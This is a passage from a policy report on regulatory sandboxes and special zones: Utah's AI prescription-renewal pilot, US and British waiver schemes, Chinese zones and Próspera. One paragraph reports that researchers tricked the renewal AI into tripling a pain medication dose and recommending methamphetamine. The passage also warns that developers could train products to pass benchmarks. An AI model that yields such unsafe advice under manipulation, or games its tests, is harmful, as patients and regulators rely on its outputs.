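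Member states agreed on the recommendation within three months, and the Council announced it on 4 December. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported that the recommendation invites countries to set clear conditions on who may take part, who is liable and how a product reaches the market afterwards. Countries should also have a procedure for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm, and should make cross-border tests easier. The recommendation includes guidance on collecting and analysing results, which many fintech sandboxes lacked.

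Unlike the AI Act, the recommendation provides for sandboxes that may temporarily exempt firms from specific legal requirements. It does not change the AI Act or oblige any country to grant an exemption. But a company testing a delivery robot could soon be in one sandbox that suspends a traffic rule while also being in another where the AI Act applies in full. Divissenko sees the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That will work only if officials use the results to decide whether the suspended rule was needed, which the recommendation cannot require because it is non-binding.

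## How do sandboxes that waive rules for AI work in the United States and Britain?

Since 2024, Utah has given AI companies a kind of relief from rules that the EU's new recommendation permits but does not itself grant. Utah publishes its contracts with these companies, so outsiders can see which rules it stopped enforcing and what it asked for in return.

### How Utah's agreements work

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an office that can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company when a state rule hinders its AI product. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rule must also sign. This is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors. An agreement cannot change the rule for everyone else.

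The state can waive a rule, cap the fines for breaking it, or give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty. A company applies by explaining what its product does, who would use it and which rule is in the way. For a medical product, clinicians from outside the office look for risks to patients, and a working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board comments on the proposal. Most applicants revise their proposals several times.

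An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by up to 12 months each time. The company reports every month, and the law requires the office to audit it. Before treating patients, a company must have malpractice insurance that covers its AI or show that it can pay claims itself. The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary rule applies again.

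Like the FCA's no-action letters, the relief covers only enforcement by the agency that signed, so an injured patient can still sue. It also applies only to the state's own law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* points out that a company with a waiver in Utah has no protection from federal law or from California's.

### A law on mental health chatbots

The office spent its first six months studying mental health. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy in Utah, so a company whose chatbot talked to users about depression could not be sure it was acting legally. One of the office's first agreements was with ElizaChat, which has a mental health support app that schools can offer to teenagers, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

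In 2025 Utah's legislature passed H.B. 452, a law on mental health chatbots. A chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, and the company behind it may not sell what users reveal about their health. The law also gives companies a legal defence if they write a safety policy, file it with the state and follow it. These rules apply to every company that offers such a chatbot in Utah, including those that never spoke to the state's AI office.

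This is the clearest case so far of an AI sandbox office contributing to a general law, but the waivers probably contributed little. The office opened in May 2024 and legislators passed the bill early the next year, which left almost no time for a trial to produce results. The office seems to have learned what it needed by studying the subject and talking to people, which it could have done without the power to waive rules.

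### Renewing a prescription without a doctor

Prescription renewals are a better test of a waiver, because the product would be illegal without the waiver. Utah signed an agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant, and the service opened to patients in January 2026. The signed contract, which the state's AI policy office published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lets Doctronic's AI authorise prescription renewals. The Division of Professional Licensing promises not to punish Doctronic for practising without a licence, or the doctor named on the prescription for relying on the software. Doctronic is also exempt from the rule that remote health services must keep a medical record for each patient and give the patient access to it. Privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply.

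A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. Doctronic checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. The AI then asks whether the medicine is working, whether she has had side effects or new illnesses, what else she takes, and whether she has had any required blood tests. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they do not, or if she asks, the case goes to a doctor. The AI cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A renewal costs $4 and about 190 medicines are eligible, according to *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in the newsletter Nonalgorithmic.

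The contract has three phases. In the first, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, doctors check the next 1,000 renewals after they have gone to the pharmacy. In the third, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The first phase was originally going to end after 250 patients in total. Deseret News (2026) reported that the medicines fall into nine classes, which would have meant an average of 28 patients per class. 28 correct renewals in a row cannot rule out an error rate of 1 in 10. The office later changed the terms so that each class needs its own 250 renewals before moving to the second phase. 250 correct renewals in a row would rule out an error rate above about 1 in 83, by the rule of three. The change is an improvement, particularly for classes such as blood thinners, where errors can be dangerous and patients are fewer. The office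 also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them.

The AI prescribing pilot began as supervised technical testing, with the waiver reserved for later. A doctor was still approving every renewal in late April, although Fortune (2026) had announced the launch with the phrase "no doctor required".

### What the results show

The published figures come from several sources and measure different things:

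| Result | Who produced it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI and doctors chose matching treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases | A study whose authors include Doctronic's founders, before the pilot | The cases were urgent-care visits, not renewals |
| 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events | Doctronic | How often the AI approved a renewal it should have refused |
| 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600 | Doctronic, in reports to the state | Why it did not complete the rest |
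| 13 renewals in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over safety | Reviewing doctors | How many renewals they reviewed |

The last two rows come from reports that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic notes that the state had only then begun to check the company's figures, using ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor.

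A program could reach the 97 per cent agreement rate and still miss every unsafe request. This would happen if doctors refused 3 requests in 100 and the program approved all 100. Agreement on refusals is therefore a more useful measure. The state should be able to calculate it, because the contract requires Doctronic to report agreement on approvals and refusals separately each month.

The 13 safety disagreements are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The rate was about 1 in 180 if the doctors reviewed all 2,317 requests, but at least 1 in 46 if they reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed. Neither figure means that patients were harmed, because a doctor may have stopped the renewal in time. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements up to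 then as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst.

The low number of completed renewals has also slowed the pilot. If only renewals completed by the AI count towards the 250, at most two of the nine classes can have reached the second phase by the end of September. The pilot has therefore produced very little evidence about how safe the AI is when no doctor checks first, which is the only part of the trial that needed a waiver.

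There is even less evidence of benefit. Doctronic's proposal argued that faster renewals would stop patients from running out of medicine, especially in rural areas with few doctors. This is plausible and would be important if true, because people with chronic illnesses often have gaps in their medication. But the office postponed most measures of benefit until later phases. Its status page had only anecdotes, such as patients liking the languages the service offered and its availability at night.

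### Why doctors objected

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state in a letter to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, because a doctor has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

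The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the state could cancel it at any time. This was a good answer about the first phase, but it did not settle the board's objection to the later phases, in which the AI would send renewals before any doctor saw them.

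The most specific criticism came from researchers in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that Nonalgorithmic summarises. Some medicines on the list, including levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, are safe only if the patient has regular blood tests. The researchers found nothing in the public documents to show that the AI could see test results or doctors' notes. It can ask patients whether they have had the test, but they may not know whether the result was normal. If the AI can't see these records, its escalation rules will miss any danger that appears only in them.

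The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' health records. It compared the AI with ordinary practice, in which clinicians also renew prescriptions with incomplete information. That is the right comparison, but it needs data on how many errors the missing records cause. Two doctors and the AI could assess the same requests with and without the records, a study that would not require waiving any rules.

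The same researchers worried about who would be held responsible for a mistake. Doctronic's terms of service deny any doctor-patient relationship with the service, cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration. The state's contract preserves every legal remedy, but these terms could make those remedies hard to use. The office's FAQ states that participants may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms. Doctronic's 2025 contract contains no such ban, so the office may have added it for later pilots.

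Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that researchers tricked the AI behind the renewal service into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The office replied that the pilot's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances. The claim about typical users does not cover a person determined to get a drug, though the list of permitted medicines limits what such a person could obtain.

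Utah could waive only its own rules. Federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. When a federal regulator does not enforce its rules, a state waiver in effect removes federal protections that the state has no power to waive.

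### More pilots, stricter terms

Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes Mello, a health law scholar, who considered most of the medicines low-risk but warned of "scope creep", in which approving one use of AI soon leads to many more. Utah soon approved another company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. In April 2026 the state had defended Doctronic's pilot partly by stressing that the AI could not start new prescriptions. But ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that Utah added three pilots in October. One, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI diagnose mild acne and prescribe a cream or gel for it.

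The state has also tightened its terms. The table compares Doctronic's original contract with what the office now describes for Nolla and other pilots that diagnose and treat:

| | Doctronic, October 2025 | Diagnosis and treatment pilots, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review before a prescription goes out | One doctor | Two independent doctors |
| Condition for reducing review | 250 patients, with no minimum agreement rate | At least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops, over hundreds of cases |
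| Long-term checks | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |
| Serious harm | Company reports it, with no deadline | Report within 24 hours and return to full review |
| Malpractice cover | Not mentioned | Required |
| Outside testing | Not mentioned | Independent technical and academic reviewers |

Some gaps in the first contract mattered less in practice. Doctronic, for example, says it has a malpractice policy written for AI. Still, these are changes an office would make after finding weak points in its first attempt, and the Medical Licensing Board now has a working group that reviews proposals beforehand. The remaining problem is the threshold. An AI that passes 300 cases without missing a safety stop may still miss one in 100, and a popular acne service could have tens of thousands of patients.

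On 24 November 2026 the office published a draft bill for the 2027 legislature. According to *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), also from Nonalgorithmic, the draft would require a sandbox agreement for AI to take clinical action before a clinician's review. A review would count as meaningful only if a licensed clinician assessed the output for that particular patient before it took effect, with enough time and information to reject it, so checking a sample or checking afterwards would not be enough. By that definition, the second and third phases of Doctronic's pilot have no meaningful review.

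The draft would also forbid any agreement from waiving malpractice liability. Anyone with practical control of an AI that acts before review, including its developer, could be sued as a health care provider. An injured patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. This would address most of the worry about responsibility and remove much of what a company could gain by using a waiver to shift risk onto patients.

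The draft leaves unclear how trials would end. Current law limits agreements to three years. If the sandbox becomes the only legal place for such AI, even a product that performs well will become illegal when its agreement expires unless the legislature passes another law. Officials could come under pressure to keep extending the product's special terms, as Canada's securities regulators did with crypto platforms.

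### Texas and Delaware

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, which took effect in January 2026, created a sandbox open to AI systems in any industry. An applicant must describe the system, assess its effect on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain what the applicant will do if something goes wrong. The state's Department of Information Resources and any agency whose rules are involved must both approve the application.

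Participants in Texas can test for up to 36 months, or longer if the department finds good cause, and they report every quarter. Utah approves 12 months at a time and requires monthly reports. The Texan law is clearer about what officials may never waive because it names the protected rules in advance, while Utah leaves the limits to each contract. The protected rules are the Act's own prohibitions, which include bans on building AI to encourage suicide or violence, to discriminate unlawfully or to produce sexual images of children. A company that entered the Texan sandbox on its first day could stay until the end of 2028, so the state's record will take years to match what Utah has already published.

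Delaware is at an earlier stage. In House Joint Resolution 7 of 2025, the legislature only asked the state's AI commission to propose a sandbox for "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, though Hooper Lundy, a health care law firm, lists Delaware among the states with a sandbox framework. The resolution did not set a time limit, admit any company or waive any rule. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so a sandbox there might one day test AI in corporate administration, which would raise different risks from medicine.

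### A federal sandbox in the White House

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let companies ask for relief from federal regulations that hinder an AI product. Companies would apply to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, and that office would forward each application to the agencies responsible for the rules.

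Each agency would have 90 days to decide. If an agency did not answer in time, the White House office could presume that it had consented. A company could appeal a refusal to the same office. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a maximum of ten years.

The bill had not become law by September 2026, when the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published a critique of it. If it has not passed by January 2027, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities takes office, it will lapse and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

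Cruz argues that old regulations slow American companies down in a race with China, and that a sandbox would show Congress which ones to change. He tells critics who fear lawlessness that a sandbox is no free pass, because AI companies would still have to obey the same laws as everyone else. This is only partly true under the bill. A participant would still have to follow every rule that its waiver did not cover, but it would be exempt from a rule that its competitors had to follow. Cruz's argument that a sandbox would show Congress which regulations to change is stronger, because the bill provides for regular reports to Congress on waivers. These reports could lead to better general rules if they included results from the trials as well as the number of waivers.

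The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". "Broad" is fair because the bill extends beyond AI rules and beyond any one industry, and it would cover more regulations as more products include AI. "Unprecedented" is partly right. Federal agencies have long given companies relief from agency rules, as the CFPB did for Upstart, but a single White House office with influence over all the agencies would be new. The critique's full title also describes the deregulation as "unfettered", which goes too far, since agencies would review each application and every waiver would expire.

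The most worrying part of the SANDBOX Act is how it treats an agency's silence. Agencies sometimes ask for more time, as the CFPB did when Upstart wanted to add many variables to its credit model. Under the Act, an agency that needed more than its allotted time to understand a product might lose the chance to object, and this would happen most often with the most complicated products. Supporters have a point that officials can otherwise block an idea by never replying. A better remedy would be to require a written reason for any delay, or to let a silent agency's rule lapse only for a small trial.

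The ten-year maximum is also a problem, because it is far longer than anyone needs to find out whether a rule is useful. The bill covers deploying products as well as testing them, so in that time a company could build a national business on its waiver while competitors outside the sandbox followed the rule.

### Britain's AI Growth Lab

Most British sandboxes have not changed the law. Neither the AI Airlock nor the FCA's AI Live Testing waives any rules. In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which it could modify or suspend particular regulations for a limited time so that companies could test AI under supervision. It suggested starting with healthcare, professional services, transport and the use of robots in advanced manufacturing.

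The British government asked whether it should run the lab centrally or let individual regulators run their own, and invited evidence until early January 2026. Many of the rules come from Acts of Parliament, so ministers would need a new Act giving them the power to modify those rules for a trial. The government also considered a quicker way to make changes permanent after a successful trial. This would address a weakness of Utah's programme, where the office running a successful trial has to wait for the legislature to change the law.

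Under the proposal, the lab would not relax consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' rights or intellectual property. This list makes the lab easier to trust than the SANDBOX Act, but much depends on how ministers interpret it. For example, a rule that a qualified person must approve a prescription exists for safety. If ministers count it as a safety protection, Britain could not run a trial like Doctronic's. If they decide it is administrative, the list protects patients much less than it seems to. Parliament could avoid this dispute by naming each protected law, as Texas did for its own prohibitions.

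### From one company's waiver to a standard for all

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, admires Utah's programme but considers it a temporary solution. Its paper *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) argues that agreements with single companies invite favouritism and take too much paperwork to serve a whole industry. It recommends that, as data comes in, a state should replace these agreements with waivers for any company whose product meets a published performance benchmark. Legislators could then use the benchmarks to write permanent rules. The foundation also sees promise in zones such as the proposed Freedom Cities, but accepts that they could encourage regulatory arbitrage.

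Utah's experience supports the complaint about single-company deals. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI, one of the October entrants, all renew prescriptions, but each has its own contract and its own list of between about 20 and 200 medicines. A fourth company would have to negotiate its own deal. With a common standard, it would know in advance what it had to prove, and patients would get the same protection from every service.

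The benchmark is hard to choose, as the foundation acknowledges. The program that approves everything would meet a standard of 97 per cent agreement with doctors. A better test would include a minimum number of requests that doctors consider unsafe, set a separate limit on missed dangers for each class of medicine, and assess the AI with and without patients' records. Someone other than the company would have to choose the cases and keep them secret, or developers would train their products to pass. The company would also need to repeat the test whenever it updated the model, for the same reason that Upstart's monitor recommended a standing test.

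The foundation praises Utah for letting a new agency grant waivers, which got around established interest groups that might have blocked each change in the legislature. Doctors have a financial interest in keeping prescription renewals to themselves, but they also know which medicines need blood tests. Utah left the Medical Licensing Board out of its first agreement and brought it in afterwards, and the later contracts are better. A state that wants a benchmark the public can rely on will need doctors' knowledge from the start, though it need not give them a veto.

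## What do special economic zones and charter cities show about experimenting with law?

While Utah relaxes a few rules for one company at a time, China has changed large parts of its economic law for a whole city at once. Supporters of zones cite China's results most often. Shenzhen had about 30,000 residents in 1980, when it became one of China's first four special economic zones. The next year it attracted more than half of all foreign direct investment in the country, according to Mark Lutter's essay in favour of charter cities, *Local Governments Are Changing the World*. Its metropolitan area has since grown to more than 20 million people.

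### How a rule spreads from Shenzhen

Until the late 1980s, land users in China got land from the state for free and could not legally sell or lease it. On 1 December 1987, Shenzhen auctioned the right to use a plot of land, and a local property company won with a bid of 5.25 million yuan, according to the Shenzhen Government. A month later, the provincial legislature passed an ordinance for the zone that let holders of these rights transfer, bequeath or mortgage them (Zhu, 1994). On 12 April 1988, the national legislature amended the constitution to allow such transfers throughout China.

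The amendment came only 19 weeks after the auction, too soon for anyone to know how a land market would affect rents or farmers. Officials had learned that buyers would pay and that the reform was politically possible. The central government could also stop the land sales it had allowed. Shenzhen's sales ceased during a national austerity campaign in 1993, and the South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen land auction* later reported plans for the first auction in more than five years.

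Heilmann (2008), in *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, describes Chinese policy experimentation as a system that gives local initiative legitimacy while the central government keeps ultimate control. Local officials try a policy, and national leaders protect it, copy it or end it. Chinese officials call the spread of a successful trial "from point to surface". Heilmann (2009), in *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty*, adds that local ideas rarely get far without a senior patron.

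The trials did not always lead quickly to better policy. From 1978 to the mid-1990s, officials repeatedly experimented with state-owned companies but left their political protection and financial privileges in place. Heilmann accepts that this was wasteful in narrow economic terms. But managers and officials got used to new practices and learned what reform would cost. They could build on that experience when the Asian financial crisis and negotiations to join the World Trade Organization forced bigger changes.

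China's experiments were much less successful at providing social goods, which need active public supervision and strict enforcement by the central government. Safety rules also need both, so Shenzhen's success at attracting investors is weak evidence that a zone would be good at developing such rules.

### What 633 experiments looked like

*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) covers almost every policy experiment that China's central government coordinated between 1980 and 2020. Wang and Yang identified 633 experiments from 19,812 official documents, led by 98 ministries and commissions. The average experiment lasted a little over two years, and about 54 per cent became national policy. Most of the others stopped spreading, and officials rarely cancelled one openly.

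China's planning commission tells ministries to choose representative sites for policy experiments. To check whether they do, Wang and Yang compared economic output per person in test sites and non-participating places in the year before each experiment. The test sites were richer in 80.7 per cent of the experiments, whereas random selection would give about half. The difference was statistically significant in 50.5 per cent of the experiments, at a threshold that chance alone would meet about one time in ten.

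Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias towards richer places to motives arising from officials' careers. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22 per cent higher chance of promotion, so ambitious local leaders had a reason to volunteer. Ministers also assigned 29 per cent more experiments to provinces where they had once worked.

Local leaders also put more effort into a policy during its trial than other leaders did later. County governments spent about 5 per cent more in the relevant part of their budgets during a trial, but other counties did not increase their spending when the policy reached them.

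China's central government did not fully allow for outside factors when it judged policy trials. If a county's land revenue doubled for reasons unrelated to the trial, such as a change in interest rates, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. Officials in Beijing apparently mistook some of the county's good luck for evidence that the policy worked.

Wang and Yang found that, on average, the policies China tested had a 74 per cent smaller effect on local economic growth once they spread beyond the test sites. If a trial seemed to add one percentage point to growth, the rest of the country could expect about a quarter of a point. The smaller gain may still be worthwhile, and Wang and Yang did not compare China's experiments with imposing untested policies on everyone. But anyone reading the results of a showcase AI zone in a rich city should expect a similar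 drop elsewhere.

One of the trials shows why it helps to test a policy in a broader range of places. China let some counties bypass the city governments above them and deal directly with their province on finance. The first counties to take part were relatively rich, and they benefited. Later rounds added poorer counties, whose economies did worse afterwards. Wang and Yang calculate that a national rollout would have had a net effect of about zero, with some counties gaining and others losing. The trial ended in 2015, and the policy never went national.

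China's local officials now have less freedom to experiment. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced policies through 3.7 million documents and found that about 80 per cent of new policy ideas between 2004 and 2020 began locally. Beijing eventually adopted nearly a quarter of them. Innovation improved an official's chances of promotion before 2013, but afterwards compliance did, and local governments became twice as likely to copy central orders word for word. They estimate that the resulting mismatch between industrial policies and local conditions reduced output by 400 billion yuan. According to Wu's *Techno-Federalism*, local governments still play an important part in trying out AI policy.

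### Growth in zones, and little else

China has about 2,500 zones, according to the International Growth Centre's report *Doing Special Economic Zones right* (2019). In 2010 they produced 22 per cent of the country's output and 60 per cent of its exports. These shares do not show how much of this activity the zones caused, because the government put many of them in places where trade was likely to grow anyway.

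In *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities*, Alder, Shao and Zilibotti (2013) followed 276 cities from 1988 to 2010 and compared how a city's economy changed after it received a zone with how other cities changed over the same years. A national-level zone was associated with about 20 per cent higher output, but not with permanently faster growth. The finding also held in inland provinces, where every provincial capital gained special status in 1992, so officials had less scope to choose cities they expected to do well.

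Zones in other countries have a weaker record. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, counted nearly 5,400 zones in 147 economies in its *World Investment Report 2019*, almost half of them in China. Because few zones publish good economic data, a 2017 World Bank review estimated growth in about 350 zones across 22 countries from the brightness of their lights at night. On average, the zones grew little or no faster than their host countries, and fast early growth was hard to sustain.

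Most of this research measures output, investment, exports and jobs. Researchers know far less about whether zones affected workplace injuries, pollution or product safety. The International Growth Centre's report recommends that governments monitor both the zones and the policies they are testing, which suggests that many do not.

Even with good economic data, if a city receives several policies at once and then prospers, officials cannot tell which of them mattered. Jin Wang's *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* lists tax breaks, protection of property rights and favourable access to land among the things China's zones offered investors. China's leaders used zones like Shenzhen to explore packages of policies, but a regulator deciding whether to drop a particular AI safety test needs to know the effect of dropping that test.

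### From Romer's guarantor to a private city

Chinese zones remain under the government that writes the national law, whereas Romer's charter city would have brought in another government. A rich country such as Canada would act as guarantor for a new city in a poor country such as Haiti, and the city would in effect import Canadian institutions. Investors who did not trust Haiti to keep its promises could trust Canada. Romer later seemed to drop the requirement for a guarantor.

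The idea of charter cities soon met political obstacles. Romer was discussing one with Madagascar's president in 2008 when a plan to lease a vast area to the South Korean company Daewoo set off protests. Guards killed 28 people outside the presidential palace, and the president resigned.

Honduras passed a charter city law in 2011. Romer cut ties with the project in September 2012, after a government agency signed an agreement with a private developer. The government had also never legally established the transparency commission on which it had promised him a role. In October 2012, the Supreme Court ruled against the law. Congress then removed judges who had voted against it, and in 2013 passed a new law creating zones called ZEDEs, after their Spanish initials. The court, whose membership had changed, upheld the new law.

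Próspera opened in 2020 under the 2013 law. Weiß reports in *Unregulated tech tests* that an American company runs it and that its backers include the technology investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. It has no foreign government as guarantor, so it is a poor test of Romer's original plan, but it is the closest thing to a test of privately written regulation.

### Choosing a rulebook

A business in one of Próspera's regulated industries, such as medicine, finance or construction, has to choose the rules it will follow. A clinic could adopt the medical regulations of Honduras or of one of several dozen other countries, most of them rich. It could also write its own rules and ask the zone's authorities to approve them. Or it could operate under a general code based on common law, which makes it liable for harm but does not require a regulator to approve its treatments first.

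Liability insurers are meant to perform many of a regulator's functions. Before selling the clinic a policy, an insurer has to estimate how likely the treatment is to hurt someone. It can then demand precautions, raise the price or refuse cover. By default, a patient who is hurt takes the claim to the Próspera Arbitration Center, a private body whose arbitrators have included retired American judges. Honduran criminal law still applies.

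Making clinics pay for all the harm they add would prevent regulatory arbitrage, but arbitrators would have to award the full cost and the clinics' insurance would have to cover it. Insurers mostly estimate risk from past claims, and a new treatment has none. Insurers also have no reason to worry about losses above a policy's limit, so insurance is better at preventing ordinary accidents than rare disasters. If arbitration is confidential, other companies and regulators may never learn what went wrong.

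### Minicircle's gene therapy

The best-known medical business to use Próspera's rules is Minicircle, a biotechnology company whose funders include Thiel and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Weiß, one of Minicircle's founders hopes for a "city of longevity" where gene therapy is available to all residents.

Minicircle's main treatment carries the gene for follistatin, a protein that helps muscles grow by blocking another that limits their growth. A clinician injects small rings of DNA into the patient's fat, where cells take them up and produce follistatin for a time. In the United States, the company would have needed the FDA's permission to test this on people. In Próspera, it treated a few dozen volunteers in an early trial and sold the therapy for about $25,000. Customers have included Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur known for trying to slow his own ageing.

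Minicircle reported that volunteers gained muscle and lost fat. But the trial had no placebo group, so these changes may have come from exercise, diet or enthusiasm rather than the therapy. People who travel to a Caribbean island for an experimental longevity treatment probably look after themselves unusually well. The trial was also too small to provide much evidence about safety. If 40 people took the treatment and none was harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 13 (the 95% upper limit under the rule of three). Some harms could take years to appear, and by then patients may be back home, seeing doctors who don't know about Minicircle.

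Próspera gave adults access to a treatment they wanted, which its supporters consider a benefit in itself. It did not produce the evidence another country's regulator would need to approve or ban the therapy. Minicircle was free to run a large controlled trial there, but a company that can already sell its treatment has little reason to pay for a study that might show it does not work. Rules that require approval before sale slow companies down, but they are also the main reason companies produce such studies.

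### The dispute with Honduras

Xiomara Castro won the Honduran presidency in 2021 after promising to abolish the zones, and Congress repealed the ZEDE law unanimously in April 2022. Próspera continued to operate, arguing that Honduras had guaranteed existing investors 50 years of legal stability. In December 2022 the company behind it brought a claim for about $10.7 billion at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for arbitration between investors and governments. That is more than a quarter of what Honduras produces in a year. Most of the claim is for future profits rather than money the company had already spent.

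In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the ZEDEs had been unconstitutional from the start. Honduras had left ICSID a month earlier, but leaving does not end a case that has already begun. A new government later rejoined, and membership took effect on 16 August 2026 (Mason, 2026, *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*). Honduras hoped to attract foreign investment, and the head of its central bank said membership helped to provide clear rules (El Heraldo, 2026, *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto*).

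Honduras's return to ICSID did not restore the zones. In September, Cruz (2026) told prospective investors in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* that the zones "remain legally void". Próspera has nevertheless kept going. In June, El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) described it as consolidating its hold on land in Roatán while the arbitration went ahead.

### Who agreed to the experiment?

Lutter's case for charter cities begins with the difficulty of changing existing governments. A new city on empty land has fewer established interests to resist reform. It can help a poor country catch up by copying institutions that work elsewhere, or it can try new ones. Rising land values can fund its roads and courts. Lutter notes that China's growth has lifted about 800 million people out of poverty since 1980, so even a small chance of repeating part of that success would be very valuable.

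Supporters also argue that nobody has to live in a charter city. Tom Bell, a law professor who replied to Lutter's essay, accepts that a zone may be governed better or worse than its surroundings. But according to Cato Unbound, the online magazine that published the exchange, a zone that competes for residents and businesses has to offer rules they want.

This answers the objection about consent only for people who choose to move in. Sarah Moser of McGill University, another of the respondents, argues that many new zones are not accountable to any public and ignore the legal land rights of indigenous people. She sees something colonial in accepting land from a corrupt government and then rejecting the country's laws. Villagers in Crawfish Rock, next to Próspera, feared losing their homes because the ZEDE law allowed the state to expropriate land for a zone. Próspera promised never to use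 that power, but the villagers had not agreed to rely on its promise.

Residents' power is also limited. Próspera's parent company appoints four of the nine members of the zone's council, and major decisions need a two-thirds majority, so the company can block them. A defender could reply that Honduran governments have often served their citizens badly, and that a resident who dislikes Próspera can leave more easily than a Honduran can leave Honduras. This comparison is fair for a software developer with a foreign passport, but much less so for a family whose village borders the zone.

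### A city that lasts and a trial that can stop

The economist Lant Pritchett, who also replied to Lutter, doubts that charter cities can help the countries that most need them. He argues that a country with good institutions doesn't need one, while a country with bad institutions will plunder or undermine it. Lutter concedes that only China, and perhaps Dubai, has achieved sustained growth through zones. Honduras only partly fits Pritchett's prediction, because an elected president did much of the undermining by keeping a campaign promise.

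The Honduran dispute also shows how building a city can conflict with experimenting with law. Investors in a city need to know that its rules will last for decades, but someone must be able to end a legal experiment if it goes badly. China's leaders could halt Shenzhen's land sales as part of a national campaign, whereas Honduras faces a $10.7 billion claim because it tried to end its experiment.

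Próspera's supporters reply that no one would invest in a city if the next government could cancel it without paying compensation. A country that breaks its promises will indeed lose investment. But it also matters that the law behind Honduras's promise survived review only after Congress had changed the court, and that voters later rejected the policy. A fairer contract would state in advance who can close a zone and on what grounds, and would limit compensation to what investors had spent. Fewer investors might accept such terms, but the public would know how much it would owe for closing a zone.

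Even a well-run trial in Próspera would now have trouble influencing Honduran law. Shenzhen's land auction affected the rest of China because the national legislature was ready to adopt the new rule. In Honduras, the officials who would have to adopt Próspera's rules are bound by a court ruling that the zone itself is unlawful.

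## Which places offer or propose special zones for AI, and what would they exempt?

Próspera lets a clinic choose its own medical rules, but none of the best-known AI zones gives a frontier developer that kind of freedom. As of December 2026, none of them exempts frontier model development from a safety duty that would otherwise apply. A zone can lift only its own country's rules, and the EU's duties on general-purpose models apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it trained the model.

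Governments and companies use "zone" for several different things. Some zones speed up the construction of data centres, some relax rules on products and trials, and China's let cities try policies before the whole country adopts them.

| Scheme | Status | Who could use it | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI economic zones, US | OpenAI's proposal | Builders of data centres and power plants | Permits |
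| AI growth zones, Britain | In place since 2025 | Data-centre developers on chosen sites | Planning, grid connections |
| Special compute zones, US | Think-tank proposal | Builders of very large AI clusters | Environmental review; adds security duties |
| Special compute zones, EU | Think-tank proposal | Data-centre operators | Permit deadlines; adds security tiers |
| Freedom Cities, US | Proposal | Firms and residents on designated land | Medical trials, drones, reactors, environmental review, zoning |
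| Regulations Lab, United Arab Emirates | In place since 2019 | Firms with products that no law covers | Temporary licences |
| AI Special Zone, Oman | Created in April 2026 | Omani and foreign firms with a licence | Tax, customs, land, ownership |
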